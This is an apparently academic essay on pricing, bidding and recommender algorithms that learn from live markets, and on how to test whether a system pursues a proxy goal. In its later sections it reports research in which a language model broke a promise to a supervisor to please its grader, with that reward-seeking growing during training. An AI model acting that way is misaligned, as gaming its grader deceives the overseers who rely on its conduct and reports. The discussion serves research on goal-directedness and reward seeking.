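# Pricing, Bidding and Trading Algorithms That Learn in Live Markets, and What They Show about Goal-Directed Pursuit of Proxies

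## How algorithms learn to price, bid and trade

Algorithmic pricing software sets or recommends prices, often many times a day and without a person approving each change. Spann, Bertini and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing*, define the practice as "the use of programs to automate the setting of prices" and list travel, entertainment, retail and ride-sharing among the markets where firms have adopted it. Other programs bid for advertising space in auctions that last a fraction of a second, or buy and sell securities. Some of this software only follows instructions that a person wrote, while some records what each price or bid earned and uses the result to adjust what it does next.

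Self-adjusting software of this sort bears on an old worry that a machine built to raise a number may do so in ways its owner neither wanted nor foresaw. A familiar commercial example is the recommender, which picks the next video or article to show and which engineers often fit to logs of past clicks. A pricing program instead acts on a market, records the profit and acts again, so it might be better evidence of what happens when a machine pursues a measured goal. That depends a good deal on how the program works, and many programs called "pricing algorithms" are quite simple.

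### What the program observes, chooses and earns

A retailer's pricing program may use rivals' prices, stock levels, the time of day, the weather and a customer's browsing history, all listed as inputs in the Canadian Competition Bureau's *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025). The program sets a price, and its reward is the number its designers want to raise, most often profit.

A bidding program observes its remaining budget and some facts about the advertising slot and the person about to see it. It chooses how much to offer, and its reward is typically the number of clicks or sales that the platform credits to the advertisement, including some sales that would have happened without it. A trading program observes recent prices, other traders' standing offers and its own holdings. It chooses what to buy or sell and at what price, and its reward is trading profit.

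A program's policy is the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes. A policy can be a simple instruction, such as "match the cheapest rival's price", or a table with thousands of entries that no person wrote.

Someone has to choose the reward that an algorithm learns from, and the choice isn't obvious. The reward is often a proxy, a measured quantity that designers set a system to raise in place of the target, which is the outcome that its owner or the public wants. *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) reports that BQool, which sells repricing software to online shops, lets sellers choose between strategies that range from maximizing turnover to maximizing profit per unit. A shop owner who picks turnover presumably has the target of making money over the years, but turnover can rise while profit suffers, for instance when the shop sells a lot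 at no margin. Shoppers have a different target, which includes low prices, so a proxy that serves the owner perfectly may serve them badly.

### The competitive price and the monopoly price

Research on pricing software uses two benchmarks. At the competitive price, which economists call the one-period Nash equilibrium, no firm could earn more in the current period by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the competing firms would charge to maximize their combined profit. Any price above the competitive one is called supracompetitive, whatever the cause.

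When firms sell identical goods at identical cost and every buyer chooses the cheapest, the competitive price falls to cost. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* that when products differ a little, firms keep some customers even at a higher price, so the competitive price is above cost. A comfortable profit margin therefore does not by itself show that prices are above the competitive level.

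*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) simulates a small market that illustrates the two benchmarks. Two sellers have no costs, and each sells a quantity equal to 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.4 times the other's price. Each earns 2.44 per period at the competitive price of 1.56 and 2.60 at the monopoly price of 2.08, so both would prefer the monopoly price. But if one seller stays at 2.08, the other does best by dropping to 1.67, which raises its own revenue to 2.78 and cuts its rival's to 2.26. Because of this temptation, economists expect high prices to fall unless something sustains them.

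### Fixed rules and fitted demand curves

The simplest design is a set of if-then rules. One commercial repricer lets a seller set a rule to stay five euros above the cheapest competitor, as long as a minimum margin is met. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) built an experimental dashboard modeled on such tools. Participants chose a starting price between 2 and 10, one rule for periods when they held the "Buy Box" (the featured offer that wins the sale), one rule for periods when they had lost it, and an instruction for prices that would fall outside the permitted range. These choices combine into 67,068 distinct strategies.

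Rules can produce behaviour that looks cleverer than it is. Suppose two sellers on that dashboard take turns setting prices, and both use the rule "go one below the other's price, and if that falls under the minimum, jump to the maximum". Prices fall from 10 to 2, jump back to 10 and repeat the cycle indefinitely. Neither program has learned anything and, as the Competition Bureau points out, only a person can change the rules.

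The design researchers call estimate-then-optimize does use results. The program fits a demand curve to past prices and sales, then posts the price that would earn the most if the curve were right. Say a seller with no costs sold 80 units at €10 and 60 at €20. The straight line through those points gives unit sales as 100 minus twice the price, and revenue along that line peaks at €25, which the seller has never tried. The program posts €25 but sells only 44 units instead of the predicted 50. It refits the line to all three points and moves the price to about €22.

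This procedure looks for the best price in the coming period, without considering what a price might teach the seller or how a rival might respond. It often leaves rivals' prices out of the demand curve altogether. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows that this omission alone can raise prices above the competitive level, though Wu and Zeevi find that prices return to that level when sellers keep experimenting enough.

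Refitting can happen online or offline, and the mathematics may be identical in both cases. Online learning means updating a policy from the results of the system's own actions while it is in use. "Online" here does not refer to the internet. A program learns online if it refits its curve each night to the sales its own prices produced and posts a new price in the morning. Offline tuning means fitting a system to recorded data, with people deciding what to deploy next. An analyst tunes offline by fitting the same curve to last year's sales, inspecting it and approving a price list for the spring.

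### Bandits

A bandit, named after the slot machine, is a learner that tries options and shifts towards those with the best results, without modelling later consequences. Bichler and colleagues trace bandit pricing to a 1974 paper by the economist Michael Rothschild, published well before online shops existed. The learner observes only the profit from the price it posted, not what another price would have earned that day. So it must sometimes explore, which means choosing an option that looks inferior to gather information about it.

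Take a shop that pays €6 for an item, gets ten visitors a day and can charge €10 or €12. Unknown to the program, half of visitors buy at €10 and four in ten buy at €12, so the true average profits are €20 and €24 a day. The program tries each price once. After that it posts the price with the better average on nine days out of ten, and on the tenth, on average, it picks one of the two at random. Researchers call this scheme ε-greedy, ε being the share of random choices. A first week might go like this:

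| Day | Price | Reason | Sales | Profit | Average at €10 | Average at €12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10 | first trial | 6 | €24 | €24 | none yet |
| 2 | €12 | first trial | 3 | €18 | €24 | €18 |
| 3 | €10 | better average | 5 | €20 | €22 | €18 |
| 4 | €10 | better average | 4 | €16 | €20 | €18 |
| 5 | €12 | exploration | 5 | €30 | €20 | €24 |
| 6 | €12 | better average | 4 | €24 | €20 | €24 |
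| 7 | €12 | better average | 3 | €18 | €20 | €22.50 |

The random draw on day 5 made the program try €12 again. Bad luck on day 2 had left €12 with an average profit of €18, while the average at €10 was moving toward its true value of €20, so a program that never explored could have stayed at €10 indefinitely. Once the averages have settled, the shop still charges €10 at random on about one day in twenty and gives up €4 of expected profit each time, an average loss of 20 cents a day. Designers often reduce ε over time for this reason.

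Exploration works differently when the market reacts to the algorithm's choices. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) describes a sequence of payoffs in which a program that always takes the option with the best record earns nothing, while sticking with either option would have paid off in about half the rounds. Some randomness in the choice protects against such sequences. Performance is usually measured by regret, the average shortfall per round against the best single option in hindsight. Regret holds the sequence of payoffs fixed, so it doesn't account for how a rival would have responded to a different price.

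The shop's bandit stores only two averages, so it has no record of what a competitor charged yesterday. If the competitor cuts its price, the change shows up only as a run of poor days.

### Reinforcement learning with memory

Reinforcement learning is the broader family of methods that learn from reward, and its members can take account of the situation in which they act and of what an action leads to. The standard example in research on pricing is Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used it for simulations in which programs learned to keep prices high. The program keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after every move:

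Q(s,a) ← (1−α)Q(s,a) + α[reward + δ max Q(s′,a′)]

Here s is the state, which is what the program observes before it acts. In the version with memory, the state consists of the prices that all firms charged in the last period or last few periods. The action a is the price the program posts, and Q(s,a) is its current estimate of the immediate and later profit from posting a in state s. The reward is this period's profit. The new state is s′, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest estimate in the table for that state across all available prices a′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry Q(s,a) moves towards the new evidence.

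The remaining parameter, the discount factor δ, sets how much the next period's value counts relative to today's. At δ = 0.9, a euro due ten periods from now counts for about 35 cents. At δ = 0, later periods count for nothing, and the program learns only which price earns the most immediately.

Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9, the learning rate α is 0.1, and the entry for some price is 200, the discounted value of earning €20 every period forever. The program posts that price and earns only €16, but moves to a state whose best entry is 230. The new estimate is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × (16 + 0.9 × 230), or 202.3. The estimate rises despite the low profit because the next state is more valuable. A bandit algorithm would have lowered its estimate, since it counts only the immediate profit.

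A program with memory and a positive discount factor δ can give up profit now because of how a rival will respond later. People choose δ, the length of the memory, the learning rate and the amount of exploration before the program posts its first price.

Q-learning is slow. With fifteen possible prices, two firms and a memory of one period, the table has 3,375 entries, and each move updates only one. Calvano and colleagues report that learning typically took hundreds of thousands of repetitions to finish, although prices began to rise much earlier. The price of an average product on Amazon reportedly changed every ten minutes in 2018, and at that pace 200,000 repetitions would take almost four years. Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning finds the best policy under certain conditions, including that its environment follows stable rules. A rival that is also learning breaks that assumption,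 and no general guarantee covers that case.

### What firms use

Public information about which algorithms companies use is incomplete, but it points mostly to the simpler designs. The most direct evidence comes from Swedish petrol stations. *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) draws on detailed data on which station used which algorithm, and when, from 2021 to 2023. Three of the four major chains used rule-based software from outside suppliers, and only a few stations used AI.

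Airline pricing looks similar, at least in Italy, where the competition authority examined fares to Sicily and Sardinia for two years. According to the OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), the authority's preliminary findings were that airlines did not yet use AI widely for pricing and that most tools still relied on rules and human control, though some airlines were testing how passengers react to different prices. The authority closed the inquiry in December 2025 with its final report, *Pricing Algorithms in Passenger Air Transport on Domestic Routes* (2025).

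Hillenbrand and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that rule-based tools remain far more common in online retail than reinforcement learning, but their source is a 2023 study. Baek and colleagues say that many firms fit demand curves and optimize against them. They also give reasons to doubt that Q-learning is common: it is complicated to build, expensive to train, and performs worse than simpler methods. Bichler and colleagues likewise see little evidence that pricing software relies on Q-learning.

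Calzolari and Hanspach catalogued 185 repricing products from 130 companies and found that vendors advertised 55 per cent of them as using AI, 40 per cent as learning demand and 27 per cent as self-learning. These shares do not reflect how many sellers use each product, and the researchers could not inspect the code. They warn that some claims may be exaggerated and note that suppliers often train self-learning repricers partly in simulated markets before release. Even an accurate "self-learning" label therefore does not show how much a product learns from live sales.

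This may be changing. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reports in *AI and collusion* (2026) that pricing algorithms have become markedly more common and more sophisticated, and that businesses can now use large language models to inform or automate their prices. It gives no figures for how many do.

The largest gap is software that big companies write for themselves, which no product catalogue covers. A few firms publicize what they do. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) cites Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, which has applied reinforcement learning to pricing on a large scale. Most firms disclose little, and economists at the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, had to infer the use of AI in pricing from job advertisements. They found that larger firms were more likely to have adopted it. The programs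 that learn most from their own results may well belong to companies that sell no pricing software and have no reason to describe what they use.

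## What would count as goal-directed pursuit of a proxy

Suppose a pricing program settles on a price well above the competitive one. Its owner may have wanted a high price and written a rule that produces it. The price may be an accident of the method, like the high prices that Baek and colleagues obtained by leaving rivals out of the demand curve. Or the program may charge that price because of what it earns. The program itself is goal-directed only in the last case, but all three can look the same from outside.

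A system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that its behaviour depends on how that behaviour affects the outcome. If a different action brought about the outcome instead, the system would switch to it. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent in much this way in *Discovering Agents*. Their example is a firm that sets its price to maximize profit. If the firm learned that its customers were more sensitive to price, it would charge a different price. They contrast the firm with a rock that is just the right size to block a pipe. The rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

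### Whose goal is it?

A thermostat is harder to classify as an agent or a non-agent than a rock is, because somebody built it to keep a room warm. Kenton and colleagues imagine altering the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still switch the heater on whenever the room was cold, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is considered together with the process that created it.

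A repricer that follows the rule "five euros above the cheapest competitor" is in the same position. If a manager checks the margins every Monday and edits the rule, the goal-directed system is the manager plus the software. Similarly, in biology, *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (2026) treats it as a fallacy to credit a part with goal-directedness that belongs only to the larger whole.

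Kenton and colleagues reason the same way about reinforcement learning. While training continues, a change in the market changes the policy. A frozen policy, which runs with learning and exploration switched off, generally does not adapt, so they attribute agency to the training process.

An older tradition uses a looser standard. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do: from its physics, from what its makers designed it to do, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called the last the intentional stance, and held that anything whose behaviour can be predicted this way reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense.

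Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They describe a "device" by its mapping from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by the function it optimizes, then use Bayes' rule to calculate which description is more probable given the observed behaviour. One of their examples is the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without searching through future moves. "It wants to win" is a much shorter description of the network than the mechanical one, which is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights.

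A frozen network can therefore be an agent under Orseau and colleagues' definition but not under Kenton and colleagues', and the same is true of a frozen table of prices. The disagreement is partly verbal. The first definition depends on how compactly a goal describes what the system does now, and the second on whether the system would change if the world did. For pricing software, it seems more useful to record the two properties separately than to choose one definition.

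### The objection that anything has a goal

Dennett himself raised the objection that a goal can be found to fit any behaviour. A lectern behaves exactly as a rational agent would if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilized world and wanted to stay there. By the same reasoning, a program that always charges €12 has the goal of charging €12. A mathematical version of the problem arises in the numerical measure developed in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), where every deterministic policy can get the top score if a goal may refer to the system's own actions.

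Dennett replied that the story about the lectern yields no predictions we didn't already have. MacDermott and colleagues define goals over outcomes and leave out the system's actions. A stronger requirement is that anyone who attributes a goal must predict what the system will do under an intervention, a deliberate change to its conditions. "It aims to charge €12" and "it aims at profit" may fit the same sales record. If customers then stop buying at €12, a system that aims to charge €12 should keep its price, while one that aims at profit should lower it. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson similarly demanded that people who attribute beliefs and desires to animals specify the conditions under which they would give up the attribution.

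Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that measures of this kind only capture how well a formal model fits a system. A mouse heading for cheese may want this piece or any piece, now or later, and its goal can always be described more finely. The problem gets harder when agents interact. If two mice race for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's reasoning, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

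The problem with descriptions is milder for pricing software than for mice, because designers chose the reward and can usually state it. Interaction is a more serious problem, because rivals' programs may be learning too. Researchers can stop a rival's program from learning during a test, but then they are studying the program of interest in an artificial market. Even then, their conclusion depends on which outcomes they thought to list, a limit that Kenton and colleagues accept for their own method.

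### Five tests

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators of AI agents mostly score performance, when they should perturb and interpret behaviour as behavioural scientists do. Five tests apply that advice to pricing, bidding and trading programs.

*Consequence learning* requires that the effects of the system's own past actions have shaped its behaviour. The shop's bandit meets this criterion because it moved to €12 after a random trial at that price earned €30. A program does not meet it if it only posts a price list that an analyst fitted to last year's sales, even if it charges the same €12.

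How a behaviour was learned matters because behaviours that look the same can diverge later. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes an experiment in which Olsson and Phelps taught people to fear a face by shocking them, by letting them watch someone else receive shocks, or by telling them to expect shocks. All three groups reacted alike when they could see the face. When it appeared too briefly for conscious sight, the people who had only been told about the shocks did not react. For machines, Schulz and Scheuber suggest a control copy that takes the same actions and receives the same rewards, but whose rewards do not depend on its actions.

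A system shows *contingent response* if, when the consequences of its behaviour change, it changes that behaviour in the direction that serves the outcome. Suppose only two in ten of the shop's visitors will now buy at €12. Expected profit at that price falls to €12 a day, against €20 at €10. A bandit that is still learning eventually goes back to €10, while a frozen copy stays at €12 and so fails this test.

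Psychologists have long run two versions of this test on animals. In one, described in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, an animal learns to press a lever for food. It then gets the food whether or not it presses, and it presses less. In the other, the experimenters make the reward worthless, for example by letting the animal eat until it is full. *Hierarchical Action Control* reserves the term "goal-directed" for actions that are sensitive to both kinds of change.

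The direction of the change matters. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that pecked at a visual signal for food, although each peck now cancelled the food. When the pecking died out, the food again followed the signal and the pecking resumed, through two full cycles in 40 trials. The pigeon's behaviour kept changing, but in response to the pairing of signal and food rather than to what pecking achieved.

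Schulz and Scheuber propose a stricter version for machines, in which researchers make the outcome worthless and then test the program without feedback, so that it can't learn from the test. A standard Q-learning program would fail because each entry in its table is a single number that combines a price's consequences with their value, and that number doesn't change without new rewards. By this standard, its prices are habits. But a program can also fail because the experiment was badly designed. Heyes and Dickinson cite rats that adjusted their work for sugar water when they went from hungry to thirsty, but only if they had earlier tasted the rewards while thirsty. A pricing program likewise needs a chance to register the changed consequences.

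*Forward-looking choice* means giving up reward now for more later. In the two-seller market from Wu and Zeevi's simulation, suppose that a rival charging the monopoly price would respond to any undercutting by charging the competitive price forever. Undercutting earns 2.78 once and 2.44 per period afterwards, while staying at the monopoly price earns 2.60 every period. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 26.0 and undercutting is worth 24.7. With a discount factor of zero, undercutting is worth more.

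A program that stays at the high price only because it has never tried the lower one makes no such choice. The shop's bandit doesn't make one when it explores either, since it never weighs the cost of a trial against what it might learn. To tell the cases apart, researchers can hold the rival's price fixed, so that undercutting no longer reduces later profit, and give the program time to learn this. A program that had kept its price high for the sake of later profit should then undercut.

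*Transfer* is reaching the same outcome in a different way when conditions change. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, pointed to animals that seek food in many ways, with no single mechanism uniting them. A pricing program that also controlled delivery charges would pass this test if it responded to a platform's price cap by raising the delivery charge to keep its profit up, without further training. Rematching experiments, in which researchers pair a learned pricing policy with an unfamiliar rival, test something similar.

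Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention a well-known non-example of reward-seeking, a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Such an agent seems to behave as intended until someone moves the coin. Other agents fail in new settings because they lack the ability, not the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this by using subtasks to estimate each language model's abilities, then measuring how fully the model uses them towards a given goal. Most models did not use them fully.

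A system has a *proxy gap* when what it raises departs from the stated target of a particular person or group. If the shop's bandit is set to maximize turnover, it settles on a price of €10, which brings in an average of €50 a day, compared with €48 at €12. The owner, who wants profit, makes €4 a day less than at €12. Maximizing profit instead would close the gap for the owner but not for shoppers. A profit-maximizing bandit that gets stuck at €10 through early bad luck is not an example of a proxy gap, because it is failing to raise its own reward. Fixed rules can have proxy gaps too, so a gap is a sign of pursuit only alongside the other tests.

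When a proxy and its target agree, we can't tell from a system's behaviour which one it follows. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two in language models. The proxy was the judgment of the grader, an automated process that scores a model's outputs, and the target was what developers wanted. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run without safety training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after training on the first set and 9 per cent after training on the second. A similar experiment on an advertising bidder would change which sales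 the platform credits to the advertisement, leave real sales the same and test whether the bids change.

### How much a finding should count

Passing a test rarely proves that a system pursues a goal. A finding's likelihood ratio is its probability if the system pursues the goal, divided by its probability if the system does not. Multiplying the earlier odds that the system pursues the goal by this ratio gives the new odds.

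In an example with made-up numbers, the probability that a program pursues its proxy starts at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. If 60 per cent of programs that pursue the proxy would pass some test, and 30 per cent of those that don't, a pass is twice as likely with pursuit as without it. A pass would then raise the probability to 33 per cent, or odds of 1 to 2, and a failure would lower the odds to 1 to 7. If the pass rates were instead 66 and 60 per cent, a pass would be only 1.1 times as likely with pursuit, and would raise the probability from 20 to about 22 per cent.

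"Better evidence" here means a ratio further from 1. Pricing programs are better evidence than recommenders tuned on recorded data if findings about them distinguish more sharply between pursuit and its absence. Passing several tests does not always provide independent evidence. A bandit that learns from its sales will usually also respond when demand changes, so counting both results in full would count much of the same evidence twice.

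The strength of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal depends on the alternative explanation. The measure used by MacDermott and colleagues compares a policy with random choice. It gives a score of 0.19 to a mouse that heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and 0.69 to one that always does. The scores are average logarithms of likelihood ratios, so eight moves out of ten towards the cheese are about seven times as likely under the best-fitting cheese-seeking model as under coin flips. For pricing software, the serious alternatives are a rule somebody wrote and a badly fitted demand curve. Both can produce high prices, so a high price alone has a likelihood ratio much nearer 1. Success at an easy goal is also weak evidence, because many policies would do well at it anyway. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a small simulated grid, the best policy's score for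 pursuing that goal fell.

Researchers can spend decades collecting findings with a ratio of 1, which two rival explanations predict equally well. Schulz and Scheuber give the example of learned helplessness, the passivity of animals after shocks they could not escape. Psychologists long explained it as a learned expectation that nothing would help. A second account, in which passivity is the default and animals with control learn to suppress it, predicted the same behaviour in every earlier shock experiment. Then Amat and colleagues silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while they were turning a wheel to end their shocks. A day later those rats were as passive as rats that had never had control, a result that only the second account predicted.

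### From one system to more capable ones

The tests support an inference from a system's behaviour to its goal. Extending that inference to more capable systems requires separate odds and likelihood ratios. Suppose the tests show beyond reasonable doubt that a Q-learning program pursues profit, and the claim at issue is that future language-model agents will pursue proxies at their owners' expense. Q-learning is designed to raise its reward, so researchers would expect this finding whether or not the claim is true, and its likelihood ratio for the claim may be close to 1.

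A finding is more likely to apply to other systems if they learn in similar ways, or if the tendency strengthens with training. Højmark and colleagues have some evidence of strengthening. A version of o3 from earlier in the same run broke its promise 40 per cent of the time in one condition and 24 per cent in the other, a difference of 16 percentage points. In the later version, the difference was 78 points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the influence of the grader's preferences also tended to rise during training. This evidence comes from one lineage of models, but it at least compares weaker and stronger training.

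What a system represents internally may matter too. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only if it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A Q-learning table has no entry for the software that computes its profit, so it could not respond to news of a change in that software until its rewards changed. Language models can represent more. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model navigating a grid had a coarse internal map of its own position and the goal's, and that its moves were broadly consistent with this map. A pricing table cannot show behaviour that depends on representing the grader, so the absence of that behaviour there is not evidence that language models lack it.

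## Learning from live consequences compared with tuning on recorded data

The shop's bandit moved to €12 because a trial at that price earned more. An analyst who fits a demand curve to last year's sales might also arrive at €12, but then a person sees the number and approves it. This contrast supports an argument for treating programs that learn in live markets as better evidence about the pursuit of proxies than recommenders tuned on recorded data:

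1. An online learner keeps an action because of the effects it measured after taking that action.
2. A system fitted to recorded data keeps predictions that match the record, and people choose which version to deploy.
3. An unplanned strategy in an online learner is therefore more likely to come from the learner's own optimization.
4. Such a strategy is therefore better evidence that the learner pursues its proxy.

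The argument works well for the bandit and the analyst, but less well for large commercial recommenders, some of which learn differently from both.

### Online learners that count only the immediate result

A bandit algorithm attributes each day's profit to that day's price. Suppose a price of €12 drives some regular customers away for good. Profits then fall on later days too, but the algorithm attributes those losses to whatever price it posts on those days, so it learns only the same-day effect of charging €12.

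Some online learners don't keep actions because of their effects. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, built to learn from users within minutes. As people click on items or ignore them, the system pairs each reaction with what it had shown and updates a training copy of the model. Every few minutes it sends the changed parameters to the copy that serves users. In a week-long live test on an advertising model, this online training beat training on stored batches by 14 to 18 per cent on AUC, a measure of how reliably a model ranks items that people clicked above items they didn't.

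These updates reward accurate predictions rather than recommendations that bring in more clicks. If the model predicts that a user will ignore a video and the user does, the prediction counts as a success even though there was no click. So Monolith learns online, but its training still favours predictions that match the record, which the argument presents as the mark of offline tuning.

### Recommenders that learn which recommendations paid off

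By 2018, YouTube was running the opposite combination, a system that learns from stored logs which actions earn reward. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a candidate generator, one of many programs that nominate videos for a separate model to rank. It was trained with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that makes a choice more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The reward reflected clicks, watch time and other activity, added up over 4 to 10 hours. The learner had no real-time control of the site. It relied on logs that arrived at intervals of several hours and mostly recorded the choices of older versions and other programs.

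A small simulation in the paper shows how learning from another policy's choices can go badly wrong. Ten items earn rewards of 1 to 10, and the old policy shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. Plain REINFORCE learns to choose each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. The items worth 5 and 6 each get about 14 per cent of the choices, and the best item gets less than 5 per cent. Chen and colleagues correct this by weighting each recorded choice by the new policy's probability of making it, divided by the old policy's probability. With the correction, the learner settles on the best item.

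On the live site, the correction nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the old model's favourites. Watch time did not change detectably, though users viewed 0.53 per cent more videos. A further correction, which accounted for YouTube showing many videos at once, raised watch time by 0.85 per cent. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, each improved version became the baseline for the next test, so the gains can't simply be added together. In both cases, the learner used the record to work out which choices would earn more reward, rather than trying to match it.

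Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, replaced the YouTube homepage's forecast of immediate engagement with one that also counted later visits. In a three-week live test, users who got the new version had sessions with more engagement time.

In the YouTube system that Ie and colleagues describe, engineers periodically train a model on the latest logs and push it to the server. Each new model estimates the long-run value of items under the policy that produced those logs. The ranker picks the items with the highest estimates, and users' reactions are recorded in the next logs. Ie and colleagues call this a form of policy iteration, in which a learner alternates between estimating the value of its policy and improving it. Q-learning does something similar after every move, while YouTube's system needed a new batch of logs. A shop that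 refits its demand curve every night is somewhere in between. The difference between online learning and offline tuning is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on how long results take to change the policy and whether a person reviews each new version.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, uses a learner with a longer horizon, described in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023). The learner is rewarded for bringing users back sooner. At each request, it chooses eight weights that set how much predicted watch time, likes, comments and other reactions count in the ranking, and the app shows the top six videos. The main reward arrives only when the user reopens the app, often hours later. In a simulator built from logs, users returned after 2.00 days on average when a simplified version of the learner counted only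 the next return, and after 1.96 days when it also counted later returns.

In a live test, the learner got people to open the app more often than a standard method for tuning ranking weights did. Its advantage grew to 0.45 per cent after about 100 days, and Kuaishou has since launched the learner fully. The reward also included watch time and likes, and the published results don't show whether the learner ever gave up watch time to bring people back. So although it was built to count later reward, nobody has shown that it makes a forward-looking choice in the strict sense.

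### Looking ahead from a fixed archive

A program can even learn to take later rewards into account without acting on anyone during training. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes a music recommender trained on an archive of five billion interactions. A like earned 1, playing a whole track earned 0.1, and each further track in the session counted for 10 per cent less. The recommender's estimated reward per session was 0.631, compared with 0.618 for a model trained to predict tracks that people liked or finished and 0.605 for one trained to predict the next track. The differences are small, and they were estimated from logs and a model of listeners' reactions, not a live test.

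Matveev and colleagues also had each recommender simulate eight-track sessions and play the first track of the best one. With enough simulated sessions, the model trained on liked and finished tracks scored slightly higher than the reinforcement learner. The same model of listeners chose the sessions and scored them, so the result is weak evidence about real listeners. Still, it means a program can plan when it makes a choice, even if its training never rewarded planning.

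They contrast their system with OneRec, another Kuaishou recommender, which is trained on its own recommendations. In their view, OneRec learns to produce output that a second model scores highly, rather than to maximize long-term reward. If they are right, only their system, which is trained on recorded data, takes later reward into account.

### Selection by A/B test

Companies usually decide which recommender to deploy by running an A/B test, which shows different versions to randomly chosen users and compares the results. *SaFRO* (2026), for example, describes a ranking method for Kuaishou's video search. Its developers first assessed it with a simulator that predicted whether users would return the next day, then tested it on live users.

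An engineer who keeps the best-performing version in an A/B test selects for its measured consequences, such as watch time, without needing to know how that version produces them. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a live test in Kuaishou's main app, where a version that generated recommendations directly raised time spent by 0.01 per cent. A version that also used a model of users' reactions to select among its recommendations raised it by 0.54 per cent. Chen and colleagues tried several settings of their correction on live YouTube users, and the worse ones reduced watch time by between 0.35 and 0.66 per cent.

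Suppose a recommender chosen this way holds people's attention by making them angry. Nobody planned that strategy. The company and its software arrived at it by optimizing together, as in the case of the manager who edits a pricing rule every Monday. An unplanned strategy can therefore arise without online learning, which the argument doesn't account for. But people choosing the best of five versions can only find a strategy that one of the five already has, whereas a pricing program may make hundreds of thousands of trials. An online learner therefore has far more opportunity to find something its designers hadn't thought of.

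### When a learner begins to exploit its effect on its own data

Outside selection can also change a learner's behaviour, even if the learner ignores the future. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define such a shift as a change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the data it later receives. A news recommender could become more accurate by predicting clicks better, or by making its audience more predictable. They call the incentive to make the audience more predictable hidden if the learner behaves as though it didn't exist, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training.

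In their simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best immediate guess is zero for both. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first stops varying in the next round, which makes it easy to predict. In another test, a program either cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on its own previous move. Defecting always gains it half a point now and loses it a full point in the next round. A program that always defects therefore loses half a point per round, while one that always cooperates scores zero. A program that values only the current round (a discount factor of zero) should still defect.

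Ordinary learners behaved as intended in both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, learners often took actions that lowered reward in the current round and raised it in later ones. The individual learners still didn't count future reward, but those that happened to cooperate had better scores and so were copied more.

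Another of their results fits the argument less well. They ran five Q-learning programs with a discount factor of zero and no outside selection, and three of them cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The programs mostly repeated their last move, so they learned mostly from cooperation after cooperation, which earns nothing, and defection after defection, which loses half a point. Their estimates for the two moves therefore stayed nearly equal, although defecting always scores more in the current round. An observer could easily mistake this cooperation for foresight. An unplanned strategy in an online learner may thus come from errors in learning from its own actions rather than from successful optimization.

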